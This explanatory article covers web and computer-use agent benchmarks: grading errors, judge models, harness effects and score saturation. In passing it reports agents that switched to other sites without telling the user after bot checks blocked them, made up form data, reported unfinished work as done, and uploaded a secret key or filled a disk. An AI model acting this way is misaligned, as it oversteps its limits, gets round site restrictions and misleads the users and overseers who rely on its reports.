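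An agent can submit a request and still get the details wrong. The second version of ClawBench first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of request to the right web address, and then whether the contents matched the instruction. TIGER-Lab gives the example of an Uber Eats order with the wrong delivery address, which would pass the first check and fail the second. The agent on the leaderboard passed the first check in 63 of 130 tasks and both checks in 24.

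Graders make mistakes too. In the DoorDash task, the judge faulted the agent for choosing one 20-piece box of McNuggets because the person had ordered two boxes of ten. But the instruction asked for "one 20 pc McNuggets". Such errors don't explain the low scores on ClawBench. When people graded the same runs, they passed 34.6% of Sonnet 4.6's and 8.5% of GPT-5.4's, while the judge passed 33.3% and 6.5%.

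### Logins, bot checks and refusals

Some failures on live websites have little to do with ability. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs on ClawBench and labelled each with one or more causes.

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| The site blocked automated visitors | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at a login or sign-up page | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
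| It got caught in a loop on a changing page | 3 |
| It made up information for a form | 2 |

Blocks and logins account for at most 13 of the 26. If that share held for all of Sonnet's failures, and every run stopped by a block or login would otherwise have succeeded, the model would have scored about 67% instead of 33%. The true figure is probably lower. The sample is small, a run that gets past a login can still fail later, and in one of the "login" cases the agent had logged in to the grocery service Instacart and then stopped.

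The sites that blocked agents include Instacart, the property site Zillow and the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter. This may be one reason job applications went so badly. Zhang and colleagues give results by subject for six of the models. Each of these tried eight job-search tasks, and together they completed only one. Other sites asked for a one-time code, a confirmation by email or billing details. The team had left out tasks with mandatory phone codes or identity checks, so such barriers are probably more common on the web than in the test.

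People completed all 153 tasks, so the pages contained everything a visitor needed. In the notation for the loop, vision improves Ω, but a block changes P, so a click that takes a person to the next page leaves the agent where it was. Better perception can help the agent recognize the block sooner, but the agent still won't have access.

Agents that recognized a block didn't always respond sensibly. When asked to apply for a flat through Zillow, GLM-5 reached a page asking it to confirm that it was human and correctly identified it as bot protection. After several failed attempts to continue, it went to a different rental site, where it submitted nothing. In other runs, agents switched from Uber Eats to a competitor without telling the user. It would have been more useful to tell the user that the site doesn't allow automated visitors, and this would also have respected the site's restriction.

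The user can supply a login, but only the site's owner can lift a block. If Zillow or Instacart allowed agents in, scores on ClawBench could rise without any change to the models.

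## How is a web task scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

A success rate depends on the agent, the pages the tasks run on, who or what grades the runs, and the harness that connects the model to the browser. Testers choose the last three, and any of these choices can move a score by ten points or more. In one set of WebArena runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 55% when human experts graded the runs and 31% when the benchmark's own checks did.

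### Saved pages, copied sites and live sites

| Setting | Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Mind2Web | 2,350 on 137 sites | Every step matches a person's recorded demonstration |
| Sandbox | WebArena | 812 on copies of six sites | The answer or the final state of the site passes a programmed check |
| Live sites | WebVoyager | 643 on 15 sites | A judge model or a person decides from the record of the run |

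Mind2Web uses saved pages that never change, so anyone can repeat a test exactly. But as Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the agent can't explore beyond the demonstrator's route, because the benchmark contains no other pages.

In a sandbox, the agent can take any route. WebArena's testers host a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site, a map and a copy of Wikipedia, and they reset the sites before each evaluation. But copying a modern website takes a lot of work, so sandboxes contain few sites. They can also lose a few tasks over time. The 2026 tests of Web$hell covered only 789 of the 812 tasks in the corrected version of WebArena, because the testers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 needed.

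Live sites are the most realistic setting and the hardest to keep constant. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two people check each of WebVoyager's tasks, which run on sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. They found several kinds of trouble:

- More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Once the date has passed, testers have to replace it. Some add eight months and others don't explain what they did, although a date further ahead can mean more clicks through a calendar.
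- Some instructions are ambiguous. One asks the agent to "book" a hotel when the task's writers only wanted it to find one.
- Some sites look different from different countries. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page, and European visitors often have to deal with a cookie notice first.
- About 15% of the tasks ask for well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre record, which a model may be able to answer from memory.

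Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to fix these problems. Their version has 535 tasks, names the site the agent must use and recalculates dates for each test. OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. The new version also removed easy tasks and stopped agents from switching to another site, so the 18-point difference doesn't show how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. Operator's results ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Several members of the team work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

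### "An Illusion of Progress?"

By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy. A language model had written many of its tasks, starting from altered Mind2Web tasks, and many needed hardly any navigation.

To test this, they built a deliberately simple search agent that writes a Google query, clicks one of the results and checks whether the answer is on the page. It does nothing else on the site. The agent solved 51% of a random sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

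They then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated demonstrations. The final set combines tasks that still worked, rewritten tasks and 75 new ones, and leaves out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. The search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones, which take a person at least 11 steps.

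Xue and colleagues ran six full agents on all 300 tasks. They gave each agent a starting page and told it not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The table also shows the verdicts of WebJudge, a judge model the team built.

| Agent | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to WebJudge | Runs on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
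| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Three of the five newer agents scored about the same as SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Xue and colleagues write that these agents underperformed SeeAct, but the differences are at most 2.7 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for 300 tasks.

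The results show that WebVoyager scores were a poor guide to how agents would do on a wider range of sites. Agents had still made some progress, since Operator and the newer Claude agent completed about twice as many tasks as SeeAct. The fall from nearly 90% to 61% has several causes: the new tasks are harder, the agents couldn't fall back on Google, and people graded the runs. Xue and colleagues didn't measure how much each change contributed.

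### Text matching and state checks

WebArena grades answers to questions with a program that compares them with reference answers. For other tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes programmatic checks of the site's state (for example, whether the item is in the cart), the final page's address, and conditions such as a price below $50.

Text matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it checks wording rather than meaning. A strict program rejects "Jan" if the reference answer is "January". A loose program that only searches for the reference text somewhere in the answer would accept "112 orders" when the right number is 12.

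A state check suits tasks that change something, because it accepts any route to the right result, but whoever writes it still has to anticipate every acceptable result. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, describes one check that is too strict and another that is too lenient. The first task asks for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the check also requires the time to be noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention. The second asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet magnified to 260%. The check only requires a lower number, so an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10% passes.

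Researchers can measure such errors by having people grade the same runs. The largest collection of human-graded runs for web agents is AgentRewardBench, from 2025. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,302 expert-labeled runs from five benchmarks, by agents on four models. The table gives success rates on AgentRewardBench's WebArena runs, as Xue and colleagues report them.

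| Model | According to experts | According to WebArena's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checks undercounted every model, but by very different amounts. Claude was 22 points ahead of Qwen according to the experts, but only about 1 point ahead according to the checks. The undercounting therefore distorted the comparison between models as well as their individual scores.

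The checks also passed runs that should have failed. The experts agreed with only 79% of the passes on WebArena. WebArena's totals are still too low, because the checks wrongly failed more runs than they wrongly passed.

### How WebArena Verified repairs the checks

*WebArena Verified* (2025) keeps WebArena's sites and replaces much of its grading. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified vague instructions and corrected faulty reference answers. For the one agent they tested, these changes reduced successes wrongly scored as failures by about 11%.

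ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* project page explains the new procedure with a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023:

1. The agent returns its answer in a fixed format. It states whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, whether it succeeded, and what it found.
2. The grader converts the answer to a standard form. "Jan" and "March" become "january" and "march", and 12 becomes 12.0.
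3. It compares the result with the reference answer, item by item.
4. For tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something, it also examines a log of the requests that the browser sent to the site.

Under the original grading, an agent could pass a task that asked for information by opening the right page, even if it never reported the information. The first step changes the rules so that the agent must also report it.

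The log of requests makes the check less dependent on a page's layout and lets researchers regrade old runs without restarting the sites. The drawback is a stricter format, so an agent can fail by filling in the form wrongly. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble with this.

### Judge models and WebJudge

Programmed checks work badly on live sites, where the right answer may change from day to day, so testers often use a judge model instead.

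WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. In its developers' test on 300 tasks, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Xue and colleagues found only 73.9% agreement with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini, mostly because the judge accepted things that agents had made up in their final answers. This is a serious weakness, since agents often report unfinished work as done. A long run also produces more screenshots than the judge can handle well.

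WebJudge avoids both problems by ignoring the final answer and selecting screenshots. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the key points, meaning the requirements that a successful run has to meet. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots at or above a set threshold go through.
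3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and decides between success and failure.

With o4-mini, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of the six agents' runs. The success rates it gave the agents differed from the human-scored rates by 3.8 points on average. The difference was 0.7 points for SeeAct but 9 points for Claude Computer Use 3.7, so Operator's lead over Claude was 11 points under WebJudge, compared with 5 points under human scoring.

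An agreement rate of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. If an agent completes 30% of its tasks, a judge that fails every run without looking agrees with people 70% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but chose which runs to pass at random. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. WebVoyager's 85.3% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.70.

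Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested WebJudge on two new sets of runs by a small agent called Fara-7B. WebJudge agreed with human graders on 72% of the first set (κ = 0.44) and 64% of the second (κ = 0.26), even though the second set used tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark WebJudge was built for. In the second set, WebJudge passed 40% of the runs that the human graders failed. The reported error rates imply that the graders passed about one in six runs in that set, while WebJudge passed nearly half.

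The agent's weakness helps explain this. When most runs fail, a judge that wrongly passes even a moderate share of them adds many points to the score. The 85% figure therefore applies only to WebJudge on six particular agents and isn't a general measure of its accuracy.

Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. When Rosset and colleagues replaced o4-mini with GPT-5.2 in WebJudge, the judge mainly became stricter. It wrongly passed fewer runs in the first set but wrongly failed more, and its overall agreement fell from 72% to 64%.

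### Better evidence for the judge

Rosset and colleagues built their own judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria before it receives the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion, selects the most relevant screenshots for each, and checks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty. Its verdicts matched people's on 81% of the first set and 88% of the second. It passed almost none of the failed runs in the first set and 8% of them in the second, but in both sets it rejected about three in ten of the runs that people had passed.

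The choice of judge greatly affects published results. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. Some of this roughly 20-point gap probably comes from the benchmark's judge passing failed tasks, but the Universal Verifier is strict, so 71.0% may be too low.

A screenshot can also leave out the evidence a judge needs. It may show a list of flats without showing whether the agent applied the price filter or happened to land on a page of cheap ones. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the requests the browser sends, which would normally include such a filter. In Online-Mind2Web runs by three agents, this judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. But it also ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the improvement may not come from the requests alone.

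A judge can estimate an agent's overall success rate fairly accurately while getting many individual runs wrong. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a judge modelled on WebJudge against human labels for 150 runs. The judge wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14, so 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, its estimate of the success rate was only 4.7 percentage points too low. Such a judge is more useful for estimating an agent's overall score than for checking whether a user's particular task is done.

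Programmed checks and judge models also make different mistakes. *Back to Basics* (2026) applied both to 3,689 runs and had a person review some of the disagreements. The person agreed with the passing grade in 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge model had passed, and in 19 of the 24 that only the programmed check had passed. The passing grade was usually right in both groups, which suggests that both methods err mostly by failing runs that had succeeded.

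A benchmark's official grader can be wrong, which complicates tests that treat its verdicts as the truth. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a new judge passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

### People as graders

All these comparisons treat human verdicts as correct, but people disagree too. In AgentRewardBench, the experts agreed on 89.3% of verdicts. No judge model can be expected to match such labels much more often than that.

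Some of the disagreement comes from unclear tasks. When Akkil and colleagues gave their graders explicit success criteria for each task, agreement reached 95.9%. Disagreement also arises because long runs are tedious to check. Rosset and colleagues showed people the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and these people changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had found a mistake they had missed. They may also have deferred somewhat to the verifier.

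Graders can also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues applied their own rules to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and rejected 8. They assume, for example, that a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site would accept a booking through another, but wouldn't accept a purchase they hadn't requested. Another team could reasonably choose different rules, and its scores would differ even if its graders made no mistakes.

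### Audits of failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each examined all the runs, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the two models had disagreed.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs (10.7% of the total), the agent had succeeded but was marked as failing. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken, so no agent could have completed it. Another 5 runs were unclear.

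| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The errors reflect how each benchmark works. WebArena's wrong verdicts came from text matching. In one run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected the answer. AssistantBench uses questions about the open web, and its broken tasks involved CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. OSWorld's checks missed valid but unforeseen solutions, and one task required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. The reviewers found no errors in WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business database.

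Most benchmarks have about 23 runs, so their individual rates are very uncertain. The overall rate of 15.3% has a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The four reviewers also differed in their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts, which ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs they all reviewed.

Gan, He and colleagues got a similar figure with a newer agent in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026). They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena in four setups and had people review the failures. Between 7.8% and 11.5% of the recorded failures were really successes, and correcting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points.

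Their results also show how grading errors can produce a false finding. In one setup, the grader passed 49 tasks when the agent had up to 15 steps and only 43 when it had up to 25, which suggested that extra steps did harm. After the review, the figures were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm had come from grading errors. Gan and colleagues mention that some agents reach a valid result and then stop or answer in a way the grader doesn't accept. A longer run may give an agent more chances to do that.

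Epoch AI reviewed the OSWorld tasks themselves, with one reviewer going through all 361 and another checking a sample. They found that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors and about 15% need only a terminal. They also found that the test keeps changing. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the instructions, the developers have since changed about another 10%, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. OSWorld scores from different years may therefore come from noticeably different tests.

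### How many points can a grader hide?

Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate of 60%, so 40% of the runs count as failures. If 10.7% of those failures were really successes, as in the review by Dong and colleagues, the grader has hidden

0.40 × 0.107 = 0.043,

or about 4.3 percentage points, and the true success rate is 64.3%. The uncertainty in the 10.7% (its 95% interval is 6.7% to 16.6%) means that the hidden part could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.6 points.

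This calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the 150 runs are representative of the benchmark and agent, and that the grader never passes a failed run.

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, as did Gan and colleagues, so their corrections could only raise the scores. If R is the reported success rate, m is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and f is the share of recorded successes that were really failures, then

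true success rate = R(1 − f) + (1 − R)m.

If a benchmark reports a 60% success rate (R), and 10.7% of the tasks it marks as failures were actually successes (m), the reported rate is correct when 7.1% of the tasks it marks as successes were actually failures (f), because the two kinds of error cancel. If f were 21%, the rate that the AgentRewardBench experts found for WebArena's original checks, the true success rate would be only 51.7%.

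The runs may also be unrepresentative because the share of recorded failures that are grading errors rises as agents improve, even if the grader gets no worse. If a grader rejects one real success in ten and never passes a failure, an agent that truly completes 30% of its tasks will have 73 recorded failures per 100 tasks, of which 3 are wrong (4%). An agent that truly completes 90% will have 19 recorded failures, of which 9 are wrong (47%).

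The sensible correction for broken tasks is to leave them out, since nobody could have completed them. If they account for 4.7% of the failures in the example, they make up 1.9% of all the tasks, and leaving them out raises the true rate from 64.3% to 65.5%.

### The harness changes the score and the bill

Even with a perfect grader, a score reflects both the model and the harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-based project, was set up to separate the two. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, for about $40,000. On Online-Mind2Web, they tried the models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The figures below come from the project's *Online Mind2Web* results page, and the costs are for the whole benchmark.

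| Model | With SeeAct | With Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

GPT-5 scores higher than Claude in the SeeAct harness but lower in Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern more widely among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Each score comes from a single run of 300 tasks, so the margin of error on the difference between two scores is almost 8 points. GPT-5's 10-point drop from SeeAct to Browser-Use is larger than that, but Claude's 3-point gain could easily be chance.

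The costs vary even more than the scores. Claude in Browser-Use completed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5 in SeeAct, at nine times the reported cost. In October 2026, the project announced that its software had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported costs of some agents but not others. If the error affected only one of these two agents, the true cost ratio is either about 5 or about 18.

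Settings within a harness also affect scores, and not always in the expected direction. In 21 of 36 comparisons across the nine benchmarks, letting a model reason more didn't raise its accuracy. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if agents couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a marker to "false". Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

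Developers who test their own agents often adjust both the harness and the grader. For its WebArena results, *Surfer 2* (2025) added short instructions for each category of task and had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer was right. These choices are reasonable, and a vote of judges may well be more accurate than text matching, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from WebArena's original checks or from WebArena Verified, which uses no judge models.

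Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search run logs for behaviour that a success rate doesn't capture. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases where an agent came across the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. In simulated flight bookings, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. A benchmark scores such a run zero, the same as a run where the agent stops and reports that it can't find the flight.

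## What happens to a benchmark once agents clear it?

Researchers usually replace a cleared benchmark with a harder one, and the best score falls. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the desktop test OSWorld. The same model completed 20.6% of the tasks on the successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, where a typical task takes a person about 48 times as long.

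A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates the best agents. The ceiling can be well below 100%. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors, so an agent that did everything right might still score only about 90%. In a June table from R&D World (2026), the leading models scored between 83.4% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified. With about 360 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 5 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

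### Repairs and replacements

A benchmark's successor often appears before agents clear the original. WebArena's first successor came out in June 2025. Eight months later, Guo and colleagues reported a score of 71.6% on the original, still below the human score of 78.24%.

| Old test | Successor | Date | What changed | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | April 2025 | 136 live sites instead of 15, no use of Google, people as graders | 61.3% |
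| WebArena | WebChoreArena | June 2025 | Longer chores with more to remember and calculate, on the same sites | – |
| OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | Corrected tasks and better graders | 43.9% (an early score, perhaps not the best) |
| OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Much longer tasks, more applications, messages that arrive during the task, about 27 checks per task | 20.6% |
| WebArena | WebArena-Pro | November 2026 | 20 applications instead of 6, a third of the tasks across several of them, audio and video | 62.3% |

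OSWorld-Verified is more a repair of OSWorld than a replacement for it. According to systems-analysis.ru, its developers corrected tasks, made the graders more robust and updated the applications and websites. The early score in the table is Claude Sonnet 4's, dated 28 July 2025 in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) has 532 tasks that test whether an agent can collect a large amount of information from a page, calculate with it, recall it several pages later, or handle unusual controls. As *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) points out, WebChoreArena has the same websites and available actions as WebArena, so an agent's results on the two can be compared directly. Vision has little to do with the added difficulty, since only 12 tasks require a screenshot, while 69 require the accessibility tree and 451 can be done with either.

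The newest successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), does add an interface barrier. It has 20 applications modelled on services such as Notion, Slack, Spotify and Airbnb, and 79 of its 300 tasks involve audio or video. In one, the agent must check whether a film about electronics shows anyone soldering. Agents can request a transcript of the sound or still frames from the video.

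To measure how much access to video and audio matters, the team selected 43 tasks that an agent can't solve from titles or thumbnails. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14.0% of them without the media tools and 48.8% with them. Nearly all of the gain came from video tasks, where it rose from 5 to 18 out of 23. On audio tasks, it rose from 1 to 3 out of 20. The lack of sound in a song's transcript may partly explain the low audio score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 2 of the 20 when it received the sound itself.

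WebArena-Pro also makes scores easier to trust in two ways. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are near copies, while each of the new tasks was written separately. The harness resets the applications before every task, so changes made during one task can't affect the next.

### What an OSWorld 2.0 task is like

One of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to:

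1. read a guide to the company's old reimbursement system;
2. find the right amounts in messy receipts and match them with emails and bank charges;
3. look up the employee's details in an earlier claim, since the instruction doesn't give them;
4. notice an email that arrives during the work and changes what the claim should contain;
5. ask the user about records that contradict each other, then check and submit the claim.

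A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. The team hosts 31 websites itself, including ones for email, banking and team chat, so each run starts from the same state.

The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it took one action at a time, compared with about 30 on the original. Tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or services, up from 1.35.

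At the end of a run, a grader checks the final state against about 27 checkpoints. Programs score nearly all of them, and a judge model accounts for 11.5% of the total score. A task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Each attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task.

Success fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and no model in this comparison completed any that take longer.

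Task length doesn't fully explain which tasks are hard for agents. Of the tasks that a skilled person should finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, although few tasks are that short. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the page. A person can close it easily, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

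Agents more often failed because they lost track of the task. In a purchasing task, new chat messages change the budget and the list of approved vendors while the agent is working. Opus 4.7 worked carefully through the spreadsheet but missed one approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file instead of using the program and overwrote a protected row. Agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes.

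Some agents did damage that the completion score doesn't measure. One uploaded a project and a secret key to a code-hosting site. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk.

### Did the score jump from 21% to 73% in a summer?

By early September 2026, developers were reporting scores between 62% and 78% on OSWorld 2.0. These scores give partial credit, measured as the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. The comparable score from June is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not the 20.6%, which gave no partial credit.

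Readers can easily mistake a partial score for the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 72.6% in the main text, but labels it a "partial score" only in a table further down. TechRadar also reported that GPT-6 "scored 72.6%". Even sites that track benchmarks use different measures. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev, a vendor that lists published results, ranks agents by partial credit because it separates them better.

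The two figures together show how an agent does on the tasks it fails to finish. If S is the average partial credit and C is the share of tasks completed, then the average credit on unfinished tasks is

u = (S − C) / (1 − C).

For Opus 4.8 this is (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206), or 43%. The table gives the same calculation for other runs that have both figures.

| Model and tester | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Credit on unfinished tasks |
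|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, benchmark's developers | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8, benchmark's developers | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
| Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | 59% |
| Fable 5.1, Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got about equally far on the tasks they didn't finish, but Opus 4.8 finished more. The later models did better on both measures, so performance did improve over the summer, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

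Its exact size is uncertain because the test changed too. A release in August altered tasks and grading. OpenAI's figures come from a subset of that release that works without internet access. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures in the table, which come from a setup with modified tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev and OpenAI. The two rows for Opus 5 show how much such differences matter. Anthropic reported that the model completed 39.6% of the tasks, while Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, got 31.4%.

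Snorkel AI's figure is the safer one to compare with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, and it suggests a gain of about 11 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Partial-credit scores also rose, from 55.7% to 70.6%, in the table Anthropic published with Opus 5.

In late November 2026, Fable 5.1 still led Steel.dev's list. Muse Spark had the best result for full completion without Anthropic's modifications, at 32.0%. The list had no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current agents may well do better.

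### How the choice of tasks sets the starting score

A new benchmark's first scores depend heavily on how its developers choose the tasks. For WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues ran an agent on each candidate task and discarded those it solved on its first attempt. This is a sensible way to remove trivial tasks, but it also lowers the scores.

Suppose a team drafts 1,000 tasks. An agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 500 easy tasks and a 10% chance of completing each of 500 hard ones, so it would average 50%. The team runs the agent once and discards every task that it completes. About 50 easy tasks and 450 hard ones remain. If the same agent tries these again, it should complete

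50 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.1 = 90

of the 500, or 18%. Its score has dropped from 50% to 18% without any change in the agent or in any single task.

A second agent that also averages 50%, but whose successes are unrelated to the first agent's, would still score about 50% on the remaining tasks. The filter therefore lowers scores most for the model used for filtering and for others with similar weaknesses. A later model can look like a big advance merely because it fails on different tasks.

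WebArena-Pro also has a separate set of 100 easier tasks for developers to practise on. The same models got very different scores on the two sets, with the same harness and 50-step limit.

| Model | Practice tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 25.3% |

If the team had published the easier set as the benchmark, it would have looked nearly solved by models that were already several months old. The gap of 44 to 51 points shows how much the choice of tasks can change a score, but it can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Kerboua and colleagues don't explain why the practice tasks are easier.

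The best score at release also depends on which agents the developers try. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% of the test tasks in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents that also offers a command line, compared with 29.3% in the simpler harness. No agent in the simpler harness scored above 30.3%, so if the developers had tested only those agents, the best score on WebArena-Pro at release would have been less than half of the actual 62.3%.

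OSWorld 2.0 describes a different method. Its developers looked for long tasks whose steps depend on each other, and for difficulties that are common in real work but rare in earlier tests. They ran leading agents on the tasks to find flaws in the grading, and the paper doesn't report removing tasks because an agent had solved them. Even so, a low starting score was to be expected, because the paper describes these difficulties as "recurring bottlenecks".

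The step limit also affects scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial-credit scores at three step limits. With 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%. With 500 steps, both scored about 49%. In these runs, GPT-5.5 could perform several actions per step and Opus 4.7 only one, so a tight limit cut off many of Opus 4.7's runs before it could finish.

### Which people set the human score?

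On the original OSWorld, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Current agents score well above 72%, but this doesn't show that they use computers better than people do.

The human score comes from the original OSWorld, which had faulty tasks and graders, while the agents' recent scores come from the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. If those faults caused some correct human work to fail, people would score higher on the repaired version. Human scores also depend on experience, because someone who edits images every day will do better on an image-editing task than someone who has never opened the program.

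Other benchmarks have much higher human scores. Students completed 88.7% of a sample of VisualWebArena's tasks. The human score on ClawBench is 100% by design, because a person had to complete each task before it was included.

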